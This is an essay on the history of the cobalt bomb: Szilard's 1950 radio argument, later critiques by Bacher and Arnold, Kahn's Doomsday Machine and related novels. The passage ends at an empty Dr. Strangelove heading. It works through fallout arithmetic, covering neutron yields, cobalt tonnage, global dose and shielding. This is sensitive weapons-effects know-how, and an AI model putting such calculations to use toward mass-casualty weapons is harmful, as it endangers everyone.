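# Szilard's cobalt bomb and the idea of a doomsday device

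## What Szilard said on the radio in February 1950

A cobalt bomb is a hypothetical hydrogen bomb that contains ordinary cobalt. The explosion would turn the cobalt into a radioactive form that stays dangerous for decades, and the wind would spread it as fallout, the radioactive material that settles to the ground after a nuclear explosion. The idea comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who argued in an American radio discussion on 26 February 1950 that a country could build hydrogen bombs that would kill everyone on earth. The cobalt bomb became the best-known example of a doomsday device, a device that could kill all or nearly all people. There is no firm evidence that any country has built or tested one, and Szilard did not want anyone to. He wanted the public to see where President Harry Truman's decision to continue work on the hydrogen bomb, announced four weeks earlier, could lead.

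### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most Americans had expected. Through the autumn, scientists and officials in Washington argued in secret over whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, a weapon that gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei and might be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The secret got out when Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado mentioned the new weapon on television. Newspapers picked up the story, while Truman would neither confirm nor deny it, according to *1950 Look at the H-Bomb*.

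On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, to continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons, including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". *The H-Bomb Crisis*, a Federation of American Scientists newsletter of 14 February 1950, collected the reactions. Twelve physicists asked the government to promise never to use the bomb first. Albert Einstein warned on television that the bomb made it technically possible to end all life. The Federation wanted a new commission to rethink atomic policy, but Truman told reporters he saw no need for one.

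The government told the public almost nothing about what the bomb was, and it watched what others wrote. When *Scientific American* was about to publish an article on the subject by the physicist Hans Bethe that April, the Commission demanded deletions. According to *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, the magazine stopped its presses and 3,000 copies of the original version were burned, although the editors had not thought any of the deleted material was secret.

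Szilard was born in Budapest in 1898. In 1933 he conceived the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron breaks up a nucleus, releasing more neutrons that break up more nuclei. In 1939 he wrote the letter, signed by Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb and urging an American programme. In 1945, after Germany's defeat, he organised a petition to restrain the use of the bomb against Japan. He moved into biology after the war, and by 1950 he was professor of biophysics at the University of Chicago.

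### Neutrons, activation and half-life

Szilard's argument rests on the neutrons that fusion releases. He assumed the fuel would be heavy hydrogen, or deuterium, whose nucleus contains one neutron. Deuterium nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only at temperatures of many millions of degrees. In 1950 the only known way to reach such temperatures on earth was to explode an ordinary atomic bomb, so one would have to start the fusion. The Austrian physicist Hans Thirring had described the reaction in a 1946 essay, which the University of Chicago reprinted in the pamphlet of the broadcast, Bethe, Brown and colleagues (1950), *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb*. Two deuterium nuclei form a helium-3 nucleus and a free neutron, which fly apart with a total energy of 3.3 million electron volts.

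About half the time, the same collision yields a different pair of products and no free neutron, so neutrons make up only a modest share of the output. The science journalist William Laurence (1950), in *The Hell Bomb*, put that share at one eighth of the fuel's weight. Szilard used a rounder figure of one tenth.

A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it, and most materials will absorb it. In a process called neutron activation, a nucleus that absorbs a neutron becomes one unit heavier and often unstable. Ordinary cobalt has a mass of 59 units. With one more neutron it becomes cobalt-60, which emits gamma rays, a penetrating radiation like X-rays, as it decays. Each neutron makes one atom of cobalt-60, which weighs about sixty times as much as the neutron, so a ton of neutrons could in principle make sixty tons of radioactive cobalt.

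How long the danger lasts depends on the half-life, the time in which half of a radioactive substance decays. For cobalt-60 it is about 5.3 years, so a quarter is left after ten and a half years and an eighth after sixteen. A weapon meant to poison the whole planet needs an intermediate half-life. A substance with a half-life of hours would decay before the winds carried it around the world, while one with a half-life of thousands of years would give off its radiation so slowly that a person living beside it would receive little in a lifetime. Cobalt-60 lasts long enough for the dust to travel and settle, but gives off most of its radiation while the same people are still alive.

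In 1950 scientists measured exposure to X-rays and gamma rays in roentgens (r). The modern unit of dose is the sievert, and 100 r of gamma rays is roughly 1 sievert. Szilard treated 1,000 r as lethal if a person received it within a short time. The lethal amount is higher when the exposure is spread over years, because the body repairs some of the damage.

### The broadcast

The *University of Chicago Round Table* was a weekly discussion programme on the NBC network. The speakers had no script, but they met beforehand to agree on an outline and exchange data. Harrison Brown, a Chicago chemist who had helped to run the wartime plutonium project at Oak Ridge, led the questions. Szilard appeared with Bethe, who had directed theoretical physics at Los Alamos and worked out how the sun produces its energy, and Frederick Seitz, a physicist from the University of Illinois. Bethe and Seitz had signed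 the statement of the twelve physicists.

Less than half of the programme was about the end of the world. Bethe began by cautioning that nobody had made a hydrogen bomb or settled how to make one, and that it might not work. If it did work, he said, the blast from a bomb a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb would reach ten times as far and flatten a hundred times the area, enough to destroy greater New York. Seitz added that the flash could cause severe burns twenty miles away.

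Brown then asked what such a weapon would cost. Szilard thought this was the wrong question, because the main expense would be defence. Coastal cities would be so exposed that the government would have to disperse their people. He put general defence at 25 billion dollars a year and dispersal at a further 15 billion, a total close to the federal government's entire annual spending at the time. He thought a general dispersal would move thirty to sixty million people under controls stricter than those of wartime. Bethe found the 15 billion estimate for dispersal surprisingly low.

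Brown then brought up radioactivity and asked whether dispersal would help against it. "In this case, it will not help at all," Szilard answered. According to a cable in the New Zealand Press Association's *Hydrogen Bombs*, Brown had said in a broadcast a week earlier that hydrogen bombs set off along a line through Prague might kill everything downwind across an area of 1,500 by 3,000 miles.

Bethe first took the question to be about carbon-14, which forms when neutrons strike nitrogen in the air and lasts for thousands of years. He said that enough bombs might make life impossible that way. Szilard agreed but had a different method in mind, since ordinary hydrogen bombs would endanger life only in very large numbers. A builder could choose an element that becomes dangerously radioactive when it absorbs neutrons, and arrange it to catch them. Szilard had done the calculation for an element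 that "will live for five years" and settles slowly over the whole earth as dust. He found that fifty tons of neutrons, from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be plenty to kill everybody. Brown compared the dust to that of Krakatoa, the volcano whose 1883 eruption sent ash around the globe, and Szilard accepted the comparison.

Szilard then raised the obvious objection, asking who would want to kill everybody on earth. He answered that a country might threaten to do so. If Russia were losing a long war and said it would detonate its bombs unless the Americans stopped, he did not think the Americans could go on.

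Szilard's physical claim was that about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, with a suitable element to absorb the neutrons, could kill every human being. His strategic claim was that no enemy could defeat a state able to do this. The two claims are less dependent on each other than the broadcast made them seem. The threat might work even if the dust fell well short of killing everyone, so long as the other side believed the threat or feared the deaths of most of its people. It might also fail if nobody believed that a government would carry it out, even if the dust were as deadly as Szilard said.

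The discussion turned to whether a country could poison only its enemy by relying on the westerly winds. Szilard thought this was a serious possibility, but one that depended on questions about the weather that nobody could yet answer. Brown drew the "ironical conclusion" that killing everyone would be easier than killing only some people, and Szilard agreed.

### How cobalt entered the story

In the published transcript, Szilard speaks of "a suitable element" and gives only its lifetime, without naming cobalt. In April 1950, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) reprinted most of the discussion with a signed note by Szilard on his calculation. The note describes an element that emits one or two gamma rays per decay, with energies between one and two million volts, and adds in square brackets "like, for instance, radioactive cobalt". Square brackets often mark an editor's insertion,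 so it is not certain that Szilard chose the example, though he signed the note.

Newspapers had already mentioned cobalt. On 28 February, Stars and Stripes (1950), the American forces' paper, reported that neutrons turn harmless atoms "like cobalt or carbon" radioactive. NZPA's *Power of New Bomb*, a cable from New York printed in New Zealand the same day, names the same two elements and attributes them to Szilard's broadcast. The shared wording suggests a common wire source, so the two reports are probably not independent. The mention of carbon is odd because it would be a poor material to pack into such a bomb. It looks like a muddled memory of Bethe's carbon-14, which forms from nitrogen in the air.

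Neither printed version of the broadcast includes the word "cobalt", and Szilard more likely than not didn't say it on the air, though only a recording could settle the question. The pamphlet has "arrange an H-bomb" where the *Bulletin* has "rig an H-bomb", and "giant gasoline bombs" where the *Bulletin* has "jellied gasoline bombs", meaning napalm. Such slips suggest a typist working by ear, who would have had no reason to drop the name of an element. However, the report in *Stars and Stripes* includes details missing from both transcripts, such as Bethe's estimate that it would take at least three years to learn whether the bomb was possible. Reporters evidently had more to go on than the printed text, perhaps a conversation with the speakers or a passage that an editor cut.

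Cobalt was in any case the natural reading of what Szilard said, since a five-year life and gamma rays of that energy closely fit cobalt-60. In the book he finished in July, Laurence used cobalt as his worked example of a bomb casing and quoted Szilard two pages later. He misquoted him slightly, giving 400 tons of heavy hydrogen instead of 500. The 400-ton figure is also what Laurence's own one-eighth share of neutrons gives.

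The first writer to use the phrase "cobalt bomb" is harder to identify. It was in print as the name of a weapon by 24 April 1954, when the magazine *Science News* ran the headline *Cobalt Bomb Possible* (1954), but it may well be several years older. The phrase is awkward to search for because it also has a peaceful meaning. The *Collins English Dictionary* defines *cobalt bomb* first as a hospital machine that treats cancer with radiation from cobalt-60.

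### What Szilard was trying to do

Szilard twice explained his purpose, and his explanation differs from some popular accounts, which say he "proposed" a cobalt bomb. At the start of the programme, in a passage that the *Bulletin* left out, Brown asked him why he had wanted the discussion. Szilard replied that the President had said the country would make hydrogen bombs but had not explained what they meant, and that the newspapers were full of statements both true and false.

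He answered more fully in a letter to the *New York Herald Tribune* on 4 March, after David Lilienthal, the recently retired chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had accused the four speakers of spreading panic. Szilard wrote that neither the President nor the Commission had told Americans what the decision would involve or what the necessary defences would cost, "yet these are things the American people must know". He agreed that scaring people served no purpose, but said that if a house was really on fire, he was against keeping it secret for fear of alarming the people inside.

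Szilard's broadcast was a thought experiment in which he assumed certain conditions and worked out what followed from them. The letter explicitly states the main condition, that it becomes possible to explode practically unlimited amounts of heavy hydrogen. It would then automatically become possible to release very large amounts of radioactivity. He offered no design for a weapon and did not suggest that the United States acquire one. His calculation revealed no secret. A footnote in the pamphlet describes it as elementary and based on public information. The footnote is signed H. B., which could stand for either Hans Bethe or Harrison Brown.

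Szilard did not regard the case as merely imaginary, though some of his colleagues did. In May the physicist Robert Bacher, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Engineering and Science, 1950) that some of the warnings then circulating described real physical possibilities, but ones too improbable to deserve serious attention at the moment. Szilard thought that governments would have a motive. A hydrogen bomb might turn out to be too heavy to carry to a target, and he argued in his letter that the harder it was to deliver, the greater the temptation would be to rig it to release radioactivity that the wind would carry.

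## Whether radioactive dust could kill everyone

Szilard's claim that radioactive dust could kill everyone depends on several conditions. The explosion has to release about fifty tons of neutrons, and cobalt has to capture nearly all of them. The dust then has to spread fairly evenly over the whole earth, give a lethal dose wherever people live, and leave them no refuge. Szilard's arithmetic on the dose is sound, but it is much more doubtful that the dust would spread evenly and that people would have no refuge. Those two conditions determine whether the dust would kill everyone or only most people.

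### The dose

In his note in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Szilard gave his assumptions and his result but not the steps between them, which are easy to reconstruct. Fifty tons of neutrons contain about 3 × 10³¹ particles. If each one turned an atom of ordinary cobalt into cobalt-60, they would use up about 3,000 tons of cobalt. The earth's surface, including the oceans, is about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so an even layer would put about 6 × 10¹⁶ radioactive atoms on each square metre. These would weigh about six millionths of a gram, too little to see.

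Each of these atoms emits two gamma rays when it decays, with a combined energy of 2.5 million electron volts. Adding up the gamma rays that would reach a person on flat, open ground, at a height of one metre, gives a total dose of roughly 140 sieverts, or 14,000 r, by the time all the cobalt had decayed. Szilard's own answer was "of the order of 10,000 r", so the two agree as well as such rough estimates can.

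The person would at first receive about 2 millisieverts an hour, close to what people normally receive from natural sources in a year. Over the first year the dose would be about 17 sieverts. Without medical treatment, a single brief dose of about 4 sieverts kills roughly half of the people who receive it, so Szilard's threshold of 1,000 r was cautious.

Several things would lower these figures. If the dust took two years to come down, nearly a quarter of the cobalt would decay on the way. Rough ground would block some of the radiation, and so would buildings, where people spend much of their time. Slow exposure would also help, but it was uncertain how much. The magazine *Time*, which attacked the broadcast within days, reported that physicists did not know how much continued radiation it takes to kill a man. The objection was fair, since later experiments found that dogs living under constant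 gamma radiation could survive total doses many times larger than a quick lethal dose. Many people might therefore live for months or years on Szilard's dust before failing bone marrow or cancer killed them. However, a total of 140 sieverts leaves a wide margin for error, and continuous exposure at a small fraction of the first year's rate can make people sterile.

The same arithmetic explains why Szilard set aside Bethe's worry about carbon-14. Its half-life is roughly a thousand times that of cobalt-60, so the same number of atoms would decay at about a thousandth of the rate. It also emits only low-energy electrons and no gamma rays, so it does little harm from outside the body. People would absorb some of it from their food, but making the air deadly with carbon-14 would take far more than fifty tons of neutrons.

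### Ten gigatons

Szilard specified 500 tons of deuterium but didn't give the size of the explosion. Laurence calculated that each ton would release as much energy as 20 million tons of TNT, so 500 tons would release about 10,000 megatons. That is equivalent to two hundred of the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, which released about 50 megatons.

This is enormous, but it is not beyond what governments have considered or built. In 1954 the physicist Edward Teller proposed a single 10-gigaton bomb, called Sundial, to advisers of the Atomic Energy Commission. The physicist Isidor Rabi dismissed the idea as an "advertising stunt", and nobody built it. Laurence had already imagined a bomb with 1,000 tons of deuterium, twice Szilard's amount, hidden in a tramp ship. By 1960 the bombs in the American stockpile had a combined yield of about 20 gigatons. They could not have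 done what Szilard described, because they had no cobalt blanket and drew much of their energy from fission, but they show that a rich country could make explosives on this scale. Brown suggested on the air that a series of smaller explosions would work in place of one giant bomb, and a government that meant to poison the whole planet would not have to carry the bombs anywhere.

Bacher was more sceptical. In Engineering and Science, he called the explosion of 500 tons of deuterium "one of the real scare stories", not impossible but "stretching probability a long way". His main reason was that the fuel would be hard to keep hot. A star is large and opaque enough to hold its heat in, but the fuel in a bomb radiates its heat away and flies apart, so much of it may never burn. Bacher added that many of the neutrons might end up in materials that do not become radioactive.

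Szilard had already conceded the point about unburned fuel. He wrote in his note that the amount a country would have to accumulate "might be considerably larger than 500 tons", and he considered 10,000 tons, which would allow for only a twentieth of it burning. He thought the United States could collect this much over ten years without appreciable strain on its economy. At Laurence's price of $4,500 a kilogram, 500 tons would have cost $2.25 billion and 10,000 tons $45 billion. The larger sum is more than the federal government then spent in a year, but spread over a decade it would have been about 1.5 per cent of American economic output, so Szilard's claim was optimistic but not absurd.

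The supply of cobalt was a harder limit. Szilard noted that the amount of the absorbing element would have to rise in proportion to the fuel, and that raw materials for some of the suitable elements might run short. A twentyfold increase would raise the cobalt needed from 3,000 tons to 60,000. Around 1950 the world's mines produced several thousand tons a year, mostly in the Belgian Congo. A determined buyer could therefore have obtained 3,000 tons, but 60,000 would have taken roughly a decade of world output.

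### Smaller estimates, and whether Szilard was bluffing

Two later estimates suggest that the bomb would be much easier to build. According to accounts of his 1961 essay, the physicist W. H. Clark thought a 50-megaton cobalt bomb could in theory be a doomsday weapon. In 2009 Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies threats to human survival, wrote in an online comment that the bomb would need many thousands of tons of metal and a yield of at least 960 megatons. Laurence's energy figure and Szilard's neutron share of one tenth allow a comparison of the three yields, assuming that the cobalt absorbs every neutron and falls evenly over the earth.

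| Yield | Deuterium burned | Neutrons | Dose in first year | Dose in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 megatons (Clark) | 2.5 tons | 0.25 tons | 0.09 Sv | 0.7 Sv |
| 960 megatons (Sandberg) | 48 tons | 4.8 tons | 1.6 Sv | 13 Sv |
| 10,000 megatons (Szilard) | 500 tons | 50 tons | 17 Sv | 140 Sv |

The 50-megaton bomb is two hundred times too small. Its cobalt could give Szilard's dose to an area about the size of Kazakhstan, but spread over the whole earth, it would raise the risk of cancer without killing people outright. Either Clark had a great many such bombs in mind or the figure is wrong.

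Sandberg's figure is also too low for the fifty tons of neutrons that he elsewhere said the bomb required. A 960-megaton explosion that produced that many neutrons would release less than one million electron volts per neutron. The fusion reaction that Thirring described releases 3.3 million per neutron, and the deuterium nuclei that fuse without producing a neutron add more energy. Sandberg wrote "at least", so his estimate is correct as a minimum, but the real figure is about ten times higher, which strengthens his point that the bomb would be very hard to build.

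Sandberg guessed that Szilard had deliberately chosen an example that nobody could build, which would have let him warn the world without giving anyone a usable weapon. The public would be frightened, and experts who saw the flaw could not explain it without revealing how many neutrons a hydrogen bomb produces, which was a closely guarded secret.

Szilard most likely believed what he said. The guess fits his cleverness, and in February 1950 nobody could have said publicly how well the fuel would burn, but his note counts heavily against it. Two months after the broadcast, he pointed out the main weaknesses himself, in print, and then argued that a country could overcome the largest of them within ten years. He would hardly have done either if he had been relying on his example being impractical. Secrecy also didn't stop critics from publishing. Bacher explained the problem of unburned fuel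 in a college magazine, and Laurence published the neutron share in a book that the Atomic Energy Commission had cleared for security.

### Poisoning a continent and poisoning the earth

The criticism in *Time* addressed both Szilard's dust and Brown's earlier claim about a line of bombs through Prague, but most of its arguments applied only to Brown's claim. Brown had also described an attack in the opposite direction, in which the Soviet Union could explode its bombs in the Pacific, a thousand miles west of California, and the radioactivity would drift across the whole United States, reaching New York in about five days.

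The unnamed physicists whom *Time* consulted replied that a mushroom cloud would be tiny compared with a continent, and that by the time it had spread far enough to cover the Soviet Union, it would be so dilute that it would be almost harmless. They also pointed out that winds in the northern temperate zone blow from the west on average but may blow in any direction on a given day.

Both arguments are strong against Brown. Laurence recounted that after the American tests at Bikini atoll in 1946, the radioactive air took about a week to travel 4,150 miles to San Francisco, where instruments could detect it but it was harmless. Teller had estimated that endangering the whole United States would take a hundred thousand to a million times the Bikini radioactivity, released off the Pacific coast. A modest number of ordinary hydrogen bombs would release far less than that.

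The two arguments have little force against Szilard. His calculation already spread the dust over the entire planet, diluting it as far as possible, and changeable winds would only help to mix it. The critics' remaining objection was that the amount of material would have to be "improbably large". This was a reasonable judgement about a 10-gigaton explosion, but they offered no calculation to counter his.

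The difference between the two schemes also explains Brown's "ironical conclusion" that killing everyone would be easier. To kill only the people in one region, an attacker has to make the dust come down in the right place. Dust that stays aloft for a year or more circles the earth many times, so a long-lived poison that rises high enough to spread widely cannot be aimed. Killing everyone would still take more material. Brown's strip of Europe and Russia covers about 2 per cent of the earth's surface, and Szilard said on the air that killing all Russians or all Americans would take far fewer bombs than killing everybody. Brown thought that the United States would be at a disadvantage in a contest of this kind, since an enemy could use the whole Pacific, while anyone attacking Russia from upwind would have to consider Western Europe. Szilard agreed that this factor favoured the Russians.

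### Uneven fallout

The average dose is a poor guide to whether anyone would survive, because fallout comes down unevenly and the dust must be lethal even where it is thinnest to kill everyone. Bacher expected that long-lived radioactivity from a bomb exploded in the air would affect all parts of the world almost equally, except where rain brought it down. The atmospheric tests of the following decades showed that he was too confident. Most of them took place north of the equator, and about three quarters of the long-lived strontium-90 they produced fell in the Northern Hemisphere, with the heaviest deposits in the middle latitudes. Rainy regions received much more than dry ones. Fallout from an explosion at ground level is even more uneven, because the explosion sucks up soil and the larger particles fall back close by.

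Uneven fallout between the hemispheres would not by itself save people in the south. If a quarter of Szilard's cobalt fell there, they would still receive half the average dose, or about 70 sieverts in all. Some smaller areas could receive much less. In a desert that got a twentieth of the average fallout, people would receive less than 1 sievert in the first year and 7 over a lifetime. Many of them would survive, though with a high risk of cancer. To make such areas deadly too, a builder would have to use more fuel and more cobalt everywhere.

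People at sea might also survive, because cobalt that falls into the ocean mixes downwards and water absorbs gamma rays well. Sandberg suggested that people on a fishing boat would have a good chance if they kept washing the dust off the deck. Small, wet islands might be safer than the middle of a continent because much of the dust around them would sink.

No one has tested any of this with a cobalt weapon. On 14 September 1957 Britain exploded a bomb of about one kiloton at Maralinga in South Australia with a small amount of cobalt inside. The cobalt was a tracer, meant to help scientists measure the explosion from the radioactivity it left behind. They regarded the experiment as a failure and did not repeat it. The test was ten million times smaller than Szilard's hypothetical explosion and was not meant to spread dangerous fallout, so it provides no evidence about whether cobalt could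 poison a continent or the whole earth.

A Soviet test gives better evidence of how long the contamination lasts. In March 1971, three nuclear charges exploded together underground as part of a plan to dig a canal, and their neutrons turned some stable cobalt into cobalt-60. Forty years later, the cobalt-60 still produced about half of the gamma radiation at the site. This confirms that neutrons from fusion can cause lasting contamination where a bomb goes off, but it doesn't show how the dust would travel.

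### Shelter

Cobalt-60's long half-life makes it a much worse problem for people in shelters than ordinary fallout, which loses most of its strength within weeks. According to the online article *cobalt bomb*, it makes waiting in shelters impractical. This is true for anyone who hopes to come out to a normal life. On open ground with Szilard's average layer, the yearly dose would take 22 years to fall to about 1 sievert and about fifty years to fall to 20 millisieverts, the average yearly limit that many countries set for radiation workers.

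But people would not have to stay underground the whole time. A metre of packed earth reduces the gamma rays from cobalt-60 roughly a thousandfold, so a person in a good shelter would receive about 20 millisieverts in the first year. An hour outside every day would add about 700 millisieverts, which is dangerous but not usually fatal when spread over a year. The yearly dose would halve about every five years.

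Survivors could also clean the ground, because the dust would at first lie near the surface. Clearing a circle with a radius of ten metres would halve the dose to a person standing in the middle, and clearing one with a radius of a hundred metres would cut it to about a tenth. Feeding people for decades would be harder, because most farmland would be too dangerous to work for long and most of the farmers would be dead. A few thousand people with large stores, a shelter and some machinery might manage it, but nearly everyone else would have none of these.

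James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, reached a similar conclusion in the most thorough study of the period. The *Bulletin* had asked him to examine Szilard's claim, and published his findings in October 1950. According to a newspaper story about the study, Arnold believed that a country might be able to build a bomb that would come close to killing everyone, using cobalt, which he considered the only practical element. It would take perhaps five or ten years and cost at least $4 billion to $40 billion, a range close to the price of the heavy hydrogen alone in Szilard's two cases. Because the burden was so great, he saw no "immediate danger" of anyone making it. The story's headline, *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, left out these qualifications, and later accounts often say only that he found the bomb feasible.

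Arnold doubted that the dust could kill everyone. Clark, writing eleven years later, also thought enough people might find refuge to outlast the radiation and start again. Neither man took much comfort from this. Arnold called it ominous that "we can come so close to a practicable method for self destruction" with the technology of 1950.

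## The threat to kill everyone, from Szilard to Kahn and Dr. Strangelove

### Szilard's ultimatum

The chance that a few people might survive would hardly reassure a government facing Szilard's ultimatum. In his scenario, Russia is about to lose a war that has lasted perhaps ten years and threatens to release the dust. The Americans could not know whether Russia was bluffing. If they kept fighting and the threat was real, they would die along with the Russians. If they stopped, Russia would avoid defeat. The United States could make the same threat, and in the transcript that Bethe and colleagues published, Szilard concluded that both countries could be "invincible".

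Brown asked whether any nation would kill everyone on earth rather than accept defeat. Szilard said he did not know whether the Russians or the Americans would do it. But he thought that either might threaten to, and he asked who would then risk ignoring the threat.

His reply implies that even a small chance that the threat is sincere could be enough to make the winning side stop. If its leaders think the death of everyone would be a thousand times worse than settling for a truce, they should stop if they see more than about one chance in a thousand that the threat is sincere. A regime facing destruction after ten years of war could easily seem that likely to mean it. This holds only if the Americans cannot find and destroy the bombs first.

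If both sides have the device, the winning side can also threaten to detonate unless the other surrenders. This threat is harder to believe than the loser's, because leaders who are about to lose everything have little left to protect, while leaders who are winning would be throwing away a victory as well as their lives. Two devices would therefore probably favour whichever side was defending, and the war would end roughly where the armies stood. Szilard's "invincible" country could avoid defeat but could not count on winning. The danger is greatest when both governments believe they are the defenders, because each then expects the other to back down.

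The threat is also less believable when it is made over something small, such as a border town. The other side has little to lose by giving way, but a government that gives way once can expect another demand. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in 1959 that if only one side is willing to risk global war, it will win every negotiation, and that no proud nation will put up with this for long.

The American strategist Herman Kahn, who quoted Russell's argument, thought a blackmailer might get around the problem by doing the damage gradually. His example was a country that cooled the earth by five degrees a year, using a process that only it could reverse. The country could show it was serious without committing suicide. Cobalt dust would not allow this, since nobody could retrieve it.

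### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Kahn was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He described the Doomsday Machine in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and published a version in the journal *Daedalus* (Kahn, 1960). *Air Force Magazine* reprinted the core of the book's passage in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*. Kahn called the machine hypothetical and almost a caricature, and he used it to examine how people thought about deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a response whose harm would outweigh the act's gains.

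Kahn's hypothetical doomsday machine could destroy all human life, and he supposed it might cost 10 billion dollars. It lies perhaps thousands of feet underground, where an enemy cannot reach it, and is connected to a computer that receives data from sensors all over the United States. If the sensors detect, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer sets off the machine without anyone giving an order. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would therefore also kill himself and his own people.

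Kahn listed six qualities that a deterrent should have and judged the machine on each.

| Quality | Kahn's judgement of the machine |
|---|---|
| Frightening | Nothing could be more so |
| Inexorable | An enemy could hardly destroy it, and nobody could lose their nerve |
| Persuasive | Even simple-minded people could understand it |
| Cheap | Probably cheaper than existing forces |
| Not prone to accidents | Better than large, scattered forces, but still too risky |
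| Controllable | No |

Kahn thought the machine would probably beat any existing or proposed weapon on the first five criteria, but he rejected it because of the sixth. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people, and "too automatically". Having a person make the decision instead of a computer would not be enough, because no Western government would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power to end the world. He wrote that most leaders would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or give way to the point of surrender, than buy such a machine.

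Kahn had once worried that some overenthusiastic colonel might order a doomsday machine after hearing him describe one. In two years of briefings, he found that military officers and civilian officials rejected the idea almost without exception. Most of the people who liked it were scientists and engineers, which he found disquieting.

### What the computer adds and removes

Szilard's threat has a weakness that Kahn's machine avoids. Once the Americans have ignored the ultimatum, the Russian leaders gain nothing by carrying out the threat, and they would die with everyone else. An opponent who sees this may call their bluff. Kahn discussed the problem under the name "rationality of irrationality", the idea that it can make sense to commit to an act that would make no sense when the time came to perform it. Kahn's computer makes the commitment real and the threat much more credible, because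 nobody has to choose to carry it out.

Kahn's computer also takes away the chance to stop. Under Szilard's threat, leaders who discovered that an attack was accidental or smaller than it first seemed could still decide not to detonate. The computer would detonate anyway if the conditions in its instructions were met. Those instructions could also contain errors, which Kahn mentioned as an important technical problem.

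Kahn thought that the immediate effects of an all-out nuclear war might kill one or two hundred million people, at a time when the world's population was about three billion. A doomsday machine would therefore kill fifteen to thirty times as many people if deterrence failed, so it would have to make failure fifteen to thirty times less likely to keep the expected number of deaths the same. Kahn did not make this calculation, but he asked how many people a country should be willing to put at risk if three billion was too many. He doubted that the people of NATO would accept a system that might kill even one billion.

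The question was as much about existing policy as about the machine. Anyone who judged weapons only by how well they deterred would have to prefer the Doomsday Machine. Almost nobody did, so Kahn concluded that either some of the weapons then under discussion were also unacceptable, or people were talking about them in the wrong way, and "very likely both".

### The two variants

Kahn divided deterrence into three types. Type I deters a direct attack, Type II deters other extreme provocations, such as an invasion of Western Europe, and Type III deters lesser offences through limited responses. The basic machine is meant for Type I, and the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" extends the same threat to Types II and III. The United States would publish a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union must not do. The computer would monitor world affairs and destroy the earth if it detected a violation.

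Kahn gave the clearest answer to the idea of using Szilard's threat for small disputes. He pointed out that the Soviets would hurry to build their own machine and publish their own code. Each code would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a doomsday machine, so nobody could obey both. Even if only one side had a machine, nobody could write rules clear enough to cover every case, and the first disagreement about their meaning would end the world.

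Under the "Homicide Pact Machine", which the *Daedalus* article calls the "Suicide Pact Machine", each side would be ready to destroy the other, and neither would build effective defences for its own people. Unlike the Doomsday Machine, it would not kill everyone. If deterrence failed, both nations would die, but neutral countries would have a much better chance of surviving. Strategists later called a similar arrangement mutual assured destruction. Kahn thought it shared many of the Doomsday Machine's faults in a milder form but was more dangerous in one respect, because people no longer found it bizarre. He wrote that the United States had come very close to adopting it as official policy.

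The names are easy to confuse. A paper from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped found in 1961, describes the Homicide Pact as automatic destruction of the world, the very outcome the pact was meant to avoid.

Kahn did not expect either superpower to build a doomsday machine, because both had too much to lose. He could imagine a government wishing for one in a crisis, but thought the crisis would end long before the machine was ready. Szilard's scenario is an exception, since a ten-year war would leave enough time to build the bombs.

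### Whether Kahn took the idea from Szilard

There is little evidence that Kahn's machine came from Szilard's broadcast. Neither the *Daedalus* article nor the magazine extract mentions Szilard or cobalt. In a note, Kahn declined to guess the device's form, but thought it would probably rely on very large amounts of radioactivity or major changes to the climate. He estimated that a well-funded project begun in 1960 could produce something close to it by 1970, for $10 billion to $100 billion, and that some especially well-prepared people might survive. These estimates resemble Arnold's from ten years earlier, but anyone who thought carefully about the problem might have reached them. *Time* noted how few technical details Kahn gave.

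Kahn's article cites *Red Alert*, a 1958 thriller with a Soviet doomsday device, but for its portrait of a general who starts a war on his own. According to Louis Menand's *New Yorker* essay on Kahn, the name "Doomsday Machine" was Kahn's but the idea came from the novel. That is possible, but Kahn's two years of briefings would have begun at about the time the book appeared, so he could also have thought of the machine independently. The sensors and the computer, at least, seem to be his addition.

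### On the Beach and Red Alert

Cobalt bombs appeared in fiction soon after the broadcast. The bookseller J. F. Ptak found them in Fritz Leiber's 1952 story *The Moon Is Green*. The best-known example is Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), in which a nuclear war has killed everyone in the Northern Hemisphere and the people of Melbourne wait for the wind to bring them the radioactive dust. Stanley Kramer filmed the novel in 1959. Shute used Szilard's physics, and made it more certain than it was, but left out his ultimatum. The countries in the novel use cobalt bombs as ordinary weapons of war, and nobody threatens or intends to kill everyone.

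The ultimatum is in *Red Alert*, published in Britain as *Two Hours to Doom*, by Peter George, a former Royal Air Force officer who wrote as Peter Bryant. In the novel, a dying American general who believes he can make the world a better place orders his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The president tries to stop them and agrees to have them shot down, but one aircraft, the *Alabama Angel*, gets through. The attack endangers the whole world because the Soviet leaders have buried hydrogen bombs with cobalt casings in the Ural mountains and mean to explode them if they face defeat. The aircraft fails to destroy its target, and the world survives.

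In *Dr Strangelove, Leo Szilard & the Doomsday Men* (2014), the historian P. D. Smith traces the bombs in George's novel to Szilard's 1950 broadcast. The plot does follow Szilard's argument closely, since in both the losing side would kill everyone. However, cobalt bombs had been common in newspapers and novels for years by 1958, so George need not have taken the idea directly from the broadcast.

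### Dr. Strangelove

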